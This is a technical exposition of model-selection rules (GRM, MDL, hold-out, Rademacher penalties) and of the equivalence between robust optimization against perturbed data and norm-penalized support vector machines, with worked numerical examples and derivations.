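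MDL fits all the noise but does best on small samples, because underfitting can raise the error more than overfitting in this problem. A function that copies the flipped labels is wrong only in the small regions around them, and MDL's noise-free error levelled off near 0.2. A function with too few changes misses whole segments, and its error can reach 0.5.

MDL drops abruptly because its code length has two minima, one at an exact fit to the training data and one at the target, and the lower one changes as the sample grows. With 2,000 examples, the exact fit takes about 0.92 bits per example and the target takes 1.01. With 4,000 examples, the exact fit takes 0.91 and the target takes 0.89, so MDL selects the target.

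Kearns and colleagues repeated the experiment at noise rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Without noise, all three methods quickly settled on the right complexity. As the noise increased, GRM beat MDL over a wider range of sample sizes. At a noise rate of 0.4, GRM did best, hold-out came second, and MDL was still fitting every label at 15,000 examples. A randomly chosen target function gave similar results, so the even spacing of the segments did not matter much.

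The MDL results depend on how the lists are coded, as Kearns and colleagues acknowledge. *Finding Cutpoints in Noisy Binary Sequences* (Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues, 1999) identified an inefficiency in that code and extended the evaluation to a revised version of MDL and a related method, minimum message length.

### Changing the weight of the penalty

To see whether a smaller penalty would help GRM, Kearns and colleagues multiplied its penalty by 0.5. The modified rule reached higher complexities sooner and had lower error on small samples. As the sample grew, however, it went past 100 changes, fitted noise, and returned to 100 considerably more slowly than MDL had. Replacing $d$ by an "effective dimension" smaller than $d$ gave similar results.

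MDL had the opposite fault, a penalty that was too light, so the experimenters multiplied its complexity term by 1.25. The rule then chose a constant classifier until the sample size was close to 2,000. MDL picks the classifier with the shortest description, and a constant classifier takes 1 bit per example. With 2,000 examples, the heavier term raises the description length of an exact fit to 1.15 bits per example and that of the target to 1.08.

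A theorem in the same paper describes this trade-off for every rule whose score increases with training error and with $d/m$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and no label noise, the error of the selected function is at most the sum of two terms. One tends to the best achievable error as the sample grows, and does so faster when the penalty is light. The other is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\tilde d\,\ln(2em/\tilde d) + \ln(9m/\delta)}{m}},$$

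where $\tilde d$ is the complexity that the rule selected. It is small only if the penalty is heavy enough to keep $\tilde d$ well below $m$. As a number, the bound is useless here. For $\tilde d = 100$, $m = 2{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is 0.98, and a noise rate of 0.2 raises it to 1.64.

### A guarantee for hold-out

Kearns and colleagues also proved that hold-out cannot do much worse than any other method trained on fewer examples. If hold-out sets aside a fraction $\gamma$ of its $m$ examples, then with high probability its error is at most the other method's error on $(1-\gamma)m$ examples, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(m/\delta)/(\gamma m)}$.

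The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the held-out examples and corrects for the number of candidates, one for each complexity. Hold-out therefore picks a candidate whose true risk is close to the lowest among them, and no method that chooses from the same candidates can get below that lowest risk.

The exception is a problem in which the last examples greatly reduce the error. If a class needs 1,900 examples before its error falls suddenly from near 1/2 to near 0, then someone who has 2,000 and trains on 1,800 still gets an error near 1/2. Holding out fewer examples lowers this risk but makes the held-out error less reliable.

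This theorem holds for any problem, whereas a given penalty suits only some. But its guarantee is weak at the sample sizes in the experiment. With 2,000 examples, 200 of them held out, and 1,800 candidates, the theorem bounds the extra true risk by 0.33 at 95% confidence. That corresponds to a noise-free error of 0.56, more than the difference between a constant classifier and a perfect one. The evidence that hold-out works well at this size comes from the experiment, where it did far better than the theorem guarantees.

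### Two problems that no fixed penalty can solve

The strongest result in the paper concerns all rules that score a class by its training error, its complexity and the sample size, including GRM, MDL and the SRM rule for polynomial boundaries. For every sample size, there are two learning problems such that hold-out succeeds on both, but each of these rules does badly on at least one. On that problem, the rule's error exceeds that of the best available choice by at least a constant that does not shrink as the sample grows.

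In one problem, the classes are the intervals classes $F_d$, the correct label is always 0, and noise flips some labels. The right number of changes is therefore 0, but the training error falls steadily as $d$ rises because each extra change lets the function fit another flipped label.

The other problem uses parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain bits of the input is odd. Functions in the class with index $d$ can use only the first $d$ bits, and the target uses the first $m/2$. A parity function that leaves out even one relevant bit is wrong on half of all inputs. In the idealized picture behind the proof, the training error therefore stays flat until $d$ reaches $m/2$ and then drops to zero.

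A rule that solves the parity problem must prefer a perfect fit with complexity $m/2$ to a poor fit with low complexity. The construction scales down the errors in the parity problem so that low-complexity functions fit even worse in the noise problem, which also has a perfect fit at complexity $m/2$. The same preference therefore leads the rule to fit the noise. With a noise rate of 0.2, the construction gives a loss of 0.08 on one problem or the other.

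Kearns and colleagues concede that the two problems must be tuned to the sample size and that parity functions may be atypical of practical learning. Their broader point doesn't depend on parity. A fixed penalty is based on one assumed relationship between training error and true risk, and no single relationship holds for all problems.

### What "structure" can mean

Xu and colleagues cite this paper for their remark that SRM is often too pessimistic on problems with more structure. "Structure" here plausibly refers to some property of the data that makes learning easier than the worst case. It can't have Vapnik's meaning, which Kearns and colleagues mention in a footnote, because he uses the word for the nested sequence of classes, and SRM always has such a sequence.

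One such property is a favourable distribution of inputs. If the inputs in the intervals problem could take only ten values, even $F_{100}$ could produce at most 1,024 labellings, and Hoeffding's inequality for a finite list would give a margin of 0.05 with 2,000 examples. The GRM penalty with the logarithm would still be about 0.5, because the VC dimension does not depend on the distribution of inputs.

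If a wide margin, meaning an empty strip, lies between the seabass and everything else, many lines separate them and small errors in placing the line do no harm. The VC bound for lines is the same with or without the strip, but penalties based on the norm or the margin can be smaller when the strip is wide.

Low noise is a partial exception because it lowers the training error, which the bound already includes. Under the lighter GRM rule, the penalty for 100 changes falls from 0.157 to 0.10 when the training error falls from 0.18 to zero.

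The obstacle to the other properties is that a distribution-free bound has the same value for every problem with the same training error, complexity and sample size. With 100 examples, the class $F_{100}$ can fit any labels. In one problem, the inputs are uniform and the labels are coin tosses, so the training error is 0 and the true risk is 1/2. In another, the inputs take ten equally likely values, each with a fixed label. The training error is again 0, and the true risk is almost certainly 0 too, because the sample almost certainly contains all ten values. A bound that holds in the first problem must be at least 1/2, so it is also at least 1/2 in the second.

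*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) extends this criticism to bounds that account for the learning algorithm but make no assumption about the distribution. It argues that these bounds cannot be tight for all distributions.

### How far the experiment supports the pessimism claim

The original GRM rule is the best evidence that a complexity penalty can be too heavy. Its penalty comes from a proved bound, but with 2,000 examples the rule would choose a constant classifier for a problem that other methods handle well. Even the version with a lighter penalty allowed too few label changes when there were fewer than about 1,500 examples.

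The rest of the paper is harder to reconcile with the claim by Xu and colleagues that the complexity term "typically" overemphasizes the regularizer. The lighter GRM rule was the best method between about 1,000 and 2,500 examples, and its advantage over MDL grew with the noise. Halving GRM's penalty led to overfitting. MDL penalized complexity too little for most of the range, and under the parity theorem a fixed penalty can be either too heavy or too light.

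The experiment also did not compare problems with more and less structure, except by varying the noise rate, and GRM's initial underfitting increased only slightly as the noise rose. It did not test the norm penalty of the support vector machine either. So the paper supports the narrower claim that penalties taken directly from worst-case bounds can be much too heavy and that no single correction fixes them on all problems. It favours hold-out as the remedy.

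### A defence of SRM in regression

In regression the learner predicts a number, and many selection rules multiply the average squared training error by a factor that grows with the number of parameters. For $N$ data points and a ratio $p$ of parameters to data points, *On the Selection of the Order of a Polynomial Model* gives the factor based on VC theory as

$$\frac{1}{1 - \sqrt{p - p\ln p + \frac{\ln N}{2N}}}.$$

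With 100 data points and 10 parameters, the factor is 2.47. Hirotugu Akaike's older rule, $(1+p)/(1-p)$, gives 1.22. The $-p\ln p$ term in the first factor plays the same role as the logarithm that Kearns and colleagues dropped from GRM, so this penalty is heavy by comparison.

Cherkassky and Ma (2003), in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression*, tested SRM on several data sets with linear estimators, subset selection and nearest-neighbour regression. SRM predicted better on every data set than the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a fixed penalty per parameter. It performed about as well as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty per parameter grows with the sample size. They were responding to a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, which had reported that SRM did poorly and AIC did better. Cherkassky and Ma attributed that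 result to a loose application of SRM.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2003), in *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"*, admitted careless errors in their simulation and changed their conclusion from "SRM performs poorly overall" to "the performance of SRM is mixed". The exchange shows that a VC-based penalty can compete with standard methods in regression. But the loss and the form of the penalty are different there, so it isn't evidence that the GRM rule with the logarithm works well on the intervals problem.

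### Penalties computed from the data

A penalty can also adapt to the problem, as Koltchinskii's random-sign penalties do. Lozano, in *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, tested one of them, the Rademacher penalty, on the intervals problem with the same target and noise rate. Computing the penalty for a class takes four steps:

1. Flip each training label with probability 1/2.
2. Find the function in the class with the lowest training error on the new labels.
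3. Do the same for the opposite of the new labels.
4. For each of the two functions, add up its mistakes on the original labels, counting +1 where step 1 kept the label and −1 where it flipped it, or the reverse. Divide the absolute value by $m$ and take the larger result.

A class that can fit any labels gets a Rademacher penalty of about 1/2, while the lighter GRM penalty reaches 0.68 at 676 changes. If the inputs took only ten values, the Rademacher penalty for $F_{100}$ with 2,000 examples would be around 0.03, because random flips at the same input mostly cancel. The penalty shrinks under such a favourable distribution even if nobody knows about it beforehand.

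Lozano used samples of 50 to 2,000 examples and averaged over ten trials. The Rademacher rule had lower error than the lighter GRM rule up to about 1,300 examples and about the same error after that. It matched hold-out up to about 900 examples and had lower error on larger samples. With 1,000 examples, the Rademacher rule's score was lowest near 100 changes, while GRM chose fewer. Kearns and colleagues asked whether a penalty could approach the right complexity faster than GRM without overfitting later, and on this problem the Rademacher penalty did.

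The test used only one target and one noise rate. It left out MDL, which might have beaten the Rademacher rule on small samples, since it had beaten hold-out on them in the earlier experiment. The theory bounds the average gap between training error and true risk by twice the average Rademacher penalty, but Lozano's rule adds the penalty only once. As with GRM, the penalty that performed well is lighter than the one the theorem supports.

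The Rademacher penalty can still be too heavy because it is computed over the whole class, including functions that fit the real labels badly and that the algorithm would never return. *Complexity regularization via localized random penalties* points out that this matters most when the best error in a class is very small. It instead computes the penalty only over functions with low training error.

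Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi (2002) gave a more general answer. They showed that any good estimate of a classifier's error can be turned into a penalty, and that the quality of the estimate determines how well the selection works. For example, the penalty can be the largest difference, over all functions in a class, between a function's error rates on the two halves of the sample. Computing it only requires flipping the labels in one half and minimizing training error.

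Hold-out also fits this scheme if the penalty is the held-out error minus the training error, since adding that penalty to the training error gives the held-out error. Kearns and colleagues were therefore contrasting penalties fixed in advance with penalties that depend on the data. Their theorem about the two problems does not cover data-dependent penalties, because these can differ between problems even at the same complexity.

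A similar result exists for regression. The ideal penalty is proportional to the number of parameters when the noise is equally strong everywhere. *The Slope Heuristics in Heteroscedastic Regression* (2011) cites a proof by Sylvain Arlot that the ideal penalty isn't a function of the number of parameters when the noise varies from place to place. It shows that a penalty estimated from held-out data is asymptotically optimal, and that an even split of the sample works.

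Theory had not yet settled whether a penalty can improve on plain hold-out. Blanchard and Massart (2007), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, called it "somewhat disappointing" that a method as crude as hold-out worked so well. They said theory could not yet justify the belief that methods using the whole sample do better. Such methods avoid wasting data, but the constants in their guarantees are too large to show the advantage. In his *Rejoinder* (2007), Koltchinskii agreed that penalties are difficult to use in practice but expected the constants to come down.

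Blanchard and Massart still saw a strong reason to keep penalties, because hold-out assumes that the held-out examples resemble the training examples. If the observations are independent but come from different distributions, as in regression at fixed input points, hold-out may fail or become meaningless.

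## The linear support vector machine as protection against perturbed data

Structural risk minimization (SRM) sets the weight of the norm penalty from a property of the hypothesis class, whereas Xu and colleagues start from the data. Suppose the seabass software measures size and brightness with small errors, so each picture's true position in the square is near the recorded one. A cautious learner could choose the line that does best when these errors are as harmful as possible. Xu and colleagues proved that if no line separates the recorded pictures, this learner and the ordinary norm-penalized support vector machine (SVM) choose the same line.

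Let there be $m$ training examples, and let example $i$ move by a vector $\delta_i$. The lengths of all the displacements may add up to at most $c$, the displacement budget. The cautious learner solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(0,\ 1-y_i(\langle w,x_i+\delta_i\rangle+b)\big).$$

For a given line, the inner maximum is the largest total hinge loss that any allowed movement can cause. The outer minimum picks the line for which this worst case is smallest. The problem has no penalty on $w$, but on non-separable data it has the same solutions as

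$$\min_{w,b}\ c\,\|w\|+\sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(0,\ 1-y_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle+b)\big).$$

The regularization strength of the SVM is therefore the displacement budget.

Similar equivalences were already known for regression. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, describe two of them. One, by El Ghaoui and Lebret, is for least squares with a penalty on the length of the coefficient vector. The other, from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor's *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), is for the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, later worked out exactly when protecting against perturbed data is equivalent to adding a penalty in linear regression.

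### Five points on a line

Let each input be a single number. The points −2 and −0.5 have the label −1, and the points −1, 0.5 and 2 have the label +1. No threshold separates the labels, because the point −1 lies between the two points with the opposite label. The score $f(x)=x$, with $w=1$ and $b=0$, keeps the arithmetic simple, though it is not the best fit to these points.

| Point | Label | Hinge loss | Only −1 moves, by 0.6 | Every point moves by 0.6 |
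|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | **3** | **3.6** | **4.8** |

With a budget of 0.6, the worst total loss is 3.6, which is the training loss of 3 plus $c\,|w| = 0.6$. Moving the point −1 to −1.6 produces this loss, and so does moving each of the three points with positive loss by 0.2. Moving the points −2 and 2 adds no loss until their scores fall from 2 to below 1.

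If every point may move by 0.6 independently, three points add to the total at once and raise it to 4.8. The learner also picks a different classifier. Under the shared budget $c$, the best score is $0.8x+0.6$ for every $c$ between 0 and 2, and it becomes constant only when $c$ is larger. When each point has its own allowance of 0.6, the best score is already the constant 1, so the classifier labels every input +1. Each classifier mislabels two of the five points.

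### The two inequalities

The theorem holds for any norm of $w$, provided that a matching norm measures the displacements. For a norm $\|\cdot\|$, the dual norm of $\delta$ is

$$\|\delta\|^* = \max\{\langle u,\delta\rangle : \|u\|\le 1\}.$$

Therefore $\langle w,\delta\rangle\le\|w\|\,\|\delta\|^*$, and for every $w$ some direction of $\delta$ gives equality. Ordinary length is its own dual. If one measures a displacement by the largest change in any single feature, the matching norm of $w$ is the sum of its absolute weights. If one measures it by the sum of the absolute changes, the matching norm is the largest absolute weight. For $w=(3,4)$, a displacement of size 0.02 can change the score by up to 0.10 when size is ordinary length, 0.14 when it is the largest single change, and 0.08 when it is the sum of the absolute changes.

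Now fix any $w$ and $b$. The first inequality states that no allowed movement raises the total loss by more than $c\|w\|$. Moving example $i$ by $\delta_i$ lowers $y_if(x_i)$ by at most $\|w\|\,\|\delta_i\|^*$. The hinge loss rises by no more than $y_if(x_i)$ falls, since $\max(0,a+t)\le\max(0,a)+t$ whenever $t\ge 0$. Adding over the examples gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(0,1-y_if(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(0,1-y_if(x_i)\big)+\|w\|\sum_{i=1}^m\|\delta_i\|^*,$$

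and the last sum is at most $c$.

For the second inequality, we need an allowed movement that raises the loss by at least $c\|w\|$. Because the data are non-separable, the line puts at least one training point on the wrong side. That point's hinge loss is above 1, so any further fall in its score raises its loss by the same amount. Using the whole budget to move only that point, in the direction that lowers its score fastest, raises its loss by exactly $c\|w\|$ and leaves all other losses unchanged.

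Together, the inequalities imply that the worst-case loss equals the penalized loss for every $w$ and $b$, so the two problems have the same solutions.

Only the second inequality uses non-separability. If we remove the point −1 from the example, the remaining four points are separable, and the score $f(x)=4x$ gives them no hinge loss. With $c=0.6$ the penalty is 2.4, but the worst movement causes a loss of only 1.4, because the point −0.5 can move 0.25 toward the boundary before its loss becomes positive. On separable data the penalized loss is thus only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the two problems can have different solutions. With a budget of 0.3, every score $wx$ with $w\ge5$ has a worst-case loss of zero on these four points, but the penalized SVM has the solution $w=2$. This difference matters for kernel methods that always separate their training data.

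Most SVM software penalizes the squared norm, so its setting $C$ must be converted to a budget $c$. If the objective is $\frac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max(0,1-y_if(x_i))$ and the fitted weight vector is not zero, comparing the slopes of the squared and unsquared norm penalties gives $c=\|w\|/C$. With $C=1$ and a fitted norm of 5, the classifier protects against a total displacement of 5, or an average of 0.005 per picture across 1,000 pictures.

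### Shared budgets and boxes

The equivalence also holds for limits other than one on the total length of the displacements. Xu and colleagues begin with a set $\mathcal N_0$ of displacements for a single example, which must contain zero, be bounded and be symmetric, such as a ball of radius $c$ around zero. An aggregated perturbation set is then a set of joint displacements that includes every case where one example moves anywhere within $\mathcal N_0$ and the others stay put. It may include only cases where each example $i$ moves by $\alpha_i\delta_i$, with $\delta_i$ in $\mathcal N_0$ and nonnegative shares $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1.

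Every such set gives the same penalty, $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal N_0}\langle w,\delta\rangle$, because the lower inequality in the proof needs only the one-example movements and the upper one needs only the sharing rule. Besides the total-length budget, Xu and colleagues list the set in which only one example may move, by up to $c$, and the set defined by $\sum_i\sqrt{c\,\|\delta_i\|}\le c$. With $c=0.6$ and five examples, this last set lets a single example move by 0.6, but if all five move equally, each can move by only 0.024. The same SVM solves all three problems, so we cannot tell from its fitted weights which kind of disturbance affected the data.

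Earlier work on robust classification mostly used box-type sets, where each example moves within its own region whatever the others do. (The regions themselves need not be boxes.) If each region is a ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case hinge loss of an example is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1-y_if(x_i)+\rho\|w\|\big),$$

a formula that Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, prove with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The norm now sits inside every hinge instead of appearing once outside the sum. Nguyen and colleagues credit this box-type model to Xu and colleagues, who in fact attribute it to earlier authors and argue against it.

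They object that a box lets many examples move by their maximum amount at the same time. The smallest box-type set that contains the shared-budget set allows each of the $m$ examples to move by the full $c$, so the total can reach $mc$ and the effective penalty can be as large as $mc\|w\|$. For 1,000 seabass pictures, a shared budget of 10 allows an average displacement of 0.01 per picture. The corresponding box lets every picture move by 10, even though the pictures lie in a square with sides of length 1.

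But the box need not have radius $c$. If each picture may move by at most 0.01, the total movement cannot exceed 10, and the box lies inside the shared-budget set. In the five-point example, a box of radius 0.12 gives a worst-case loss of 3.36, less than the 3.6 of the shared budget. Whether a box is too conservative depends on the reason for choosing its radius. The objection is strongest when the box must allow the same large movements of single points as the shared budget.

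*An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) drops the norm penalty from the SVM and instead lets each training point vary within its own box. It reports an effect similar to regularization on 100 samples of wine data. The test set had 50 of those samples, so one extra mistake changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

### The perturbation bound

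The first inequality in the proof holds for separable and non-separable data alike, and it gives a guarantee about new data. Suppose a test set is a displaced copy of the training set. Each test example $x_i'$ has a training partner $x_i$ with the same label $y_i$, and the displacements $\|x_i'-x_i\|^*$ add up to at most $c$. Then for every $w$ and $b$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(0,1-y_if(x_i')\big)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(0,1-y_if(x_i)\big)+c\,\|w\|.$$

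For example, suppose 200 training pictures have a total hinge loss of 30 under a score with $\|w\|=5$, and the 200 test pictures lie on average 0.02 from their partners, so $c=200\times0.02=4$. The total hinge loss on the test set is then at most $30+4\times5=50$. Since each mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, the classifier misclassifies at most 50 of the 200 test pictures.

The inequality bounds the gap in the SVM's hinge loss between the two sets. Xu and colleagues describe the penalty as bounding the gap in classification errors, but that gap can be much larger. Suppose $\|w\|=5$ and all 200 training pictures lie on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of 0.001. The training error is zero. If each picture moves by 0.002 across the boundary, every test picture is misclassified, although the average hinge loss rises only from 0.995 to 1.005. The bound still holds, but it is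 vacuous as a bound on the error rate. A perturbation bound gives a useful limit on the error rate only when the training hinge loss is small, which requires most examples to lie well inside the correct side of the boundary.

A PAC bound includes a complexity term because, among many classifiers, one may fit the sample by luck. The perturbation bound needs no such term, because it follows from geometry for each classifier separately. It therefore holds for all linear classifiers at once, including one that an algorithm picks after a long search. It also holds however the examples were generated. Even if all the training pictures showed the same fish, the inequality would be true for any test set that meets its conditions.

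The guarantee depends on its conditions as a PAC bound depends on its sampling assumption. One condition is that partners have the same label. If a test picture is at the same point as a training picture with a score of 2 but has the opposite label, the displacement is zero, yet the loss rises from 0 to 3. When two classes overlap, partners often have different labels, however close they are. Another condition, raised earlier, is that someone must know $c$ without having seen the test examples.

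A richer class of boundaries can make the displacement larger. For a quadratic boundary in the seabass square, the bound applies to distances in the five features $(s,b,s^2,sb,b^2)$, where the boundary is linear. Near the corner $s=b=1$, a small step in the square can become 2.6 times as long in the five dimensions. The factor is 5 for cubic boundaries and about 8 for quartic ones. For a weight vector of a given norm, a higher degree therefore weakens the guarantee for the same movement of the pictures, although no VC dimension appears in the formula.

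### Choosing the budget and the norm

Xu and colleagues argue that noise is a physical process, so someone who studies the application can use what they learn about the noise to choose the penalty. They give several ways to do this.

If the probability distribution of the noise is known, one can set $c$ to the smallest number that the total displacement stays below with probability $1-\eta$, which is easy to estimate by simulation. For example, if the software's errors in size and brightness are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average displacement of a picture is 0.0125, and the total for 1,000 pictures stays below about 12.9 with probability 95%. With that value of $c$, there is a 95% probability that the penalized objective is at least as large as the total hinge loss on the pictures' true positions. This guarantee covers all lines at once, because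 the total displacement doesn't depend on the line.

The same noise gives a fairer comparison with boxes. For a box to contain all 1,000 displacements with 95% probability, each of its balls needs a radius of about 0.044. The loss could then rise by up to $44\|w\|$ instead of $12.9\|w\|$, which is why Xu and colleagues call boxes considerably more pessimistic in this setting. The actual rise is smaller if most pictures lie far beyond the margin, since those pictures add nothing to the loss.

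A budget based on measurement noise protects against errors in recording the same fish, but it does not account for how far the next thousand fish will lie from these. The guarantee therefore covers only corrupted copies of the training data, and extending it to new pictures takes an additional argument.

If only the total displacement $c$ is uncertain, one can put a prior distribution on it. The penalized objective is linear in $c$, so averaging it over the prior replaces $c$ with its expected value. For example, if totals of 5 and 25 are considered equally likely, $c$ becomes 15. Xu and colleagues suggest this for a training set that mixes several data sets with known noise levels, and they remark that it is hard to imagine anyone having a prior on regularization coefficients themselves.

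The 2008 version of the paper also proposes splitting the training sample into two halves and treating one as a disturbed copy of the other. The size of the disturbance can guide the choice of $c$, and its direction the choice of norm. If pictures paired across the halves lie 0.03 apart on average, an SVM trained on all 1,000 pictures would use $c=30$. This distance measures variation between different fish, which is closer to what the perturbation bound needs for new data. But the two halves will rarely contain equal numbers of seabass, so some pictures cannot be paired with one of the same label. The method also assumes that future pictures will differ from the training set as one half differs from the other, which is much the same assumption as in hold-out validation.

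Xu and colleagues replaced this suggestion in the 2009 journal version with an example about the shape of the disturbance. When lighting changes between photographs, every pixel changes greatly, but by nearly the same amount. Xu and colleagues represent this with displacements of length at most $c_1$ that differ from a uniform shift by at most $c_2$, with $c_2$ much smaller than $c_1$. If a weight vector's entries sum to zero, a uniform change in brightness does not affect the score, and the penalty is only $c_2\|w\|$. If its entries are all equal, the penalty is $c_1\|w\|$. With $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0.1$, the second penalty is 10 times the first for weight vectors of the same length.

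When some features are noisier than others, the set of possible perturbations is better modeled as an ellipsoid than as a ball. If feature $j$ has noise of scale $s_j$, the penalty becomes $c\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2w_j^2}$, which is equivalent to dividing each feature by its noise scale and then using the ordinary norm. Suppose size has noise scale 1 and brightness has noise scale 4. The weights $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ for size and brightness both have length 5, but their penalties are $16.3c$ and $12.6c$, so the learner favors the weights that rely more on size. Xu and colleagues interpret the common practice of rescaling features to equal variance in this way, as helping when the noise in a feature is proportional to its spread.

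In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) trained SVMs with different norm penalties to detect spam and malicious PDF files, then altered the malicious test examples to evade detection. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, so the natural measure of displacement is the sum of the absolute changes, and the matching penalty is the largest absolute weight. The SVM with that penalty lost accuracy most slowly as more features were altered. This supports the advice to match the penalty to the disturbance, although the experiment measured accuracy under attack, not ordinary generalization.

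Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, built a classifier around the same advice. It replaces each training point with a Gaussian cloud, uses the average hinge loss over the cloud, and lets an adversary choose the cloud's shape within a limit on its total variance. The only tuning parameter is the variance of the noise, which a user can estimate from the physics of the sensor or the application. In Ginodi's experiments, it matched the SVM and did slightly better in some cases.

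### How the advice differs from SRM's

SRM's regularization strength for the SVM, $c=4R\sqrt m$, can be computed without knowing the noise. For 1,000 seabass pictures, it is about 179. As a displacement budget, this protects against an average movement of 0.18 per picture, which is large in a square with sides of length 1. The budget from the measurement noise is 12.9, about 14 times smaller.

The comparison depends on the sample size, so it doesn't show that SRM regularizes too heavily in general. SRM's $c$ grows with $\sqrt m$, so the penalty per picture shrinks as $m$ grows, because sampling error averages out. The noise budget grows in proportion to $m$, because taking more pictures doesn't make any one recording more accurate. With 10,000 pictures, SRM's $c$ is 566 and the noise budget is 126. The two are equal at about 200,000 pictures, and beyond that the noise budget is the heavier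 penalty.

SRM's value covers the difference between a random sample and the distribution it came from, whereas the noise value covers errors in the recorded positions. So a smaller noise value is no evidence that SRM's value is too large. Showing that would require the distance between the training pictures and new ones, or a direct measurement of test error at both settings, and Xu and colleagues provide neither in the paper. Their 2009 version drops the statement that the complexity term typically overemphasizes the regularizer and keeps only the weaker remark about pessimism.

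## Support vector machines on random samples, linear and with kernels

The perturbation bound needs a limit on the distance between the training pictures and new ones, and knowing the measurement noise doesn't provide one. Xu and colleagues get a limit by assuming that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. In a large sample, almost every test example is then close to a training example with the same label. They use this to bound the true risk of the support vector machine (SVM), first for linear boundaries and then for kernels, which allow curved ones.

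### Pairing test examples with training examples

Suppose the camera supplies $m$ training pictures and $m$ test pictures. A test picture and a training picture can form a pair if they have the same label and lie at most a distance $c$ apart, and each picture may belong to only one pair. Form as many pairs as possible, and let $\gamma$ be the share of test pictures left over. Then every $w$ and $b$ satisfy

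$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \gamma + c\,\|w\| + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(0,\,1-y_if(x_i)\big).$$

The perturbation bound applies to the paired pictures. No training picture is paired twice, so the bound counts each training loss at most once. The unpaired test pictures could be anywhere, so the bound counts all of them as mistakes.

Here $c$ is a distance per picture, and the matching budget for the whole sample is $mc$. In the earlier example, 200 training pictures had a total hinge loss of 30 under a score with $\|w\|=5$. If 180 of the 200 test pictures have partners within 0.02, the bound on the test error is $0.10+0.10+0.15=0.35$.

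Each paired picture may move by the full $c$ independently of the others, so this step uses a box-type uncertainty set, which Xu and colleagues call too conservative for training. That conservatism does no harm here because the radius $c$ limits the distance within each pair, not the total over the whole sample.

The pairing also avoids a problem that the perturbation bound has when the classes overlap. If 60% of the pictures in some small region show seabass, then both samples contain roughly 60% seabass there, and most pictures can be paired with one that has the same label. The overlap still raises the bound by increasing the training hinge loss.

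The true risk is the average test error over all possible test samples, so the inequality also bounds the true risk if one replaces $\gamma$ by its average over test samples.

### How many examples the pairing needs

To show that $\gamma$ becomes small, Xu and colleagues divide the input space into square cells with side length $c/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features. The diagonal of each cell has length $c$, so any two pictures with the same label in the same cell can form a pair. Counting each cell once per label gives $T_c$ cells.

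The rest of the argument compares counts. Let $N_t$ be the number of training pictures in cell $t$, and $p_t$ the probability that a picture lands there. The Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality limits how far all the counts together stray from their expected values:

$$P\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T_c}|N_t-mp_t|\ \ge\ 2\sqrt m\,s\Big)\ \le\ 2^{T_c}e^{-2s^2}.$$

The same holds for the test pictures. If both sets of counts are close to their expected values, they are close to each other, and few pictures remain unpaired. Combining the two inequalities gives

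$$P(\gamma\ge\lambda)\ \le\ \exp\Big(-\frac{m\lambda^2}{8}+(T_c+1)\ln 2\Big).$$

In the seabass square with $c=0.1$, the cells have sides of length 0.071. Fifteen of them cover each side of the square, which makes 225 cells, or 450 with the two labels. For at most 10% of the test pictures to remain unpaired with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so $m$ must be at least

$$\frac{8}{0.1^2}\,\big(451\ln 2+\ln 20\big)\approx 252{,}000.$$

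The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. The table keeps $c=0.1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and 95% confidence, and every feature lies between 0 and 1.

| Features | VC dimension of linear boundaries | Cells, both labels | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 450 | 252,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 11,664 | 6.5 million |
| 5 | 6 | 13 million | 7 billion |
| 10 | 11 | $2\times10^{15}$ | $1.2\times10^{18}$ |

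For comparison, the uniform bound based on the VC dimension requires about $600\,C^2$ pictures for lines in the plane and a margin of 0.1, where $C$ is a constant that the fundamental theorem does not specify. That is 600 pictures if $C=1$ and 15,000 if $C=5$.

Part of the 252,000 comes from loose steps in the proof. If a cell holds 12 training pictures and 9 test pictures, the difference of 3 is the number of unpaired training pictures, and no test picture is unpaired. The sum of these differences over all cells is the number of unpaired pictures in both samples together, so $\gamma$ is at most half of this sum divided by $m$. This bound cuts the requirement to a quarter, about 63,000.

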